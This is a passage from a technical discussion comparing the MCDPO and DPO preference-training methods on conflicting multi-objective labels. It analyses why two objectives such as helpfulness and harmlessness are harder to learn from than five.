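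The difference between the two columns overstates the benefit of handling conflicts, because MCDPO also adds new network modules and a supervised training stage, and can steer away from "lose" while generating. With the same additions but only one label per pair, models averaged 73.5% to 75.4% for the four labels with complete results. A fairer comparison is how far each method's score fell when it was trained only on conflict pairs, which was 7.7 points for DPO and 4.1 for MCDPO. Four of the six scores also came from the models that had supplied the labels. On the other two, MCDPO trained on conflicts won about 74% of comparisons, against 57% and 62% for DPO, so its gains were not limited to scores from the labelling models. As Jang and colleagues note, errors in the labelling models still limit the quality of the result.

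### Two objectives are harder than five

The result may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness. With five labels, a pair counts as a conflict even if four of them agree, so the model can still learn from many conflict pairs what it means to win on most objectives. With two labels, every conflict pair is either "win, lose" or "lose, win". Let h be a response's helpfulness and s its harmlessness. At equal weights, the first condition teaches the model about h − s and the second about s − h, which is the same information with the sign reversed. Neither determines h + s, which the model needs when a user asks for "win, win".

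With three objectives, this problem can disappear. The model learns three different combinations of the rewards from the conditions "win, win, lose", "win, lose, win" and "lose, win, win", and adding them gives the sum of all three rewards. MCDPO can also avoid the problem by randomly replacing some outcomes with "tie" during training. The model then learns about helpfulness alone from "win, tie" and about harmlessness alone from "tie, win". It would still have to combine the two correctly in a request it had never seen in training.

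In the earlier dataset of three requests, where every pair sets a harmful answer against a refusal, MCDPO with these ties could in principle learn separately what makes an answer useful and what makes it safe. It might not generalise well enough to write an answer that is both, since no training pair contains one. Jang and colleagues' model did perform well when asked to win on every objective after training only on conflicts, but that test used images and five labels.
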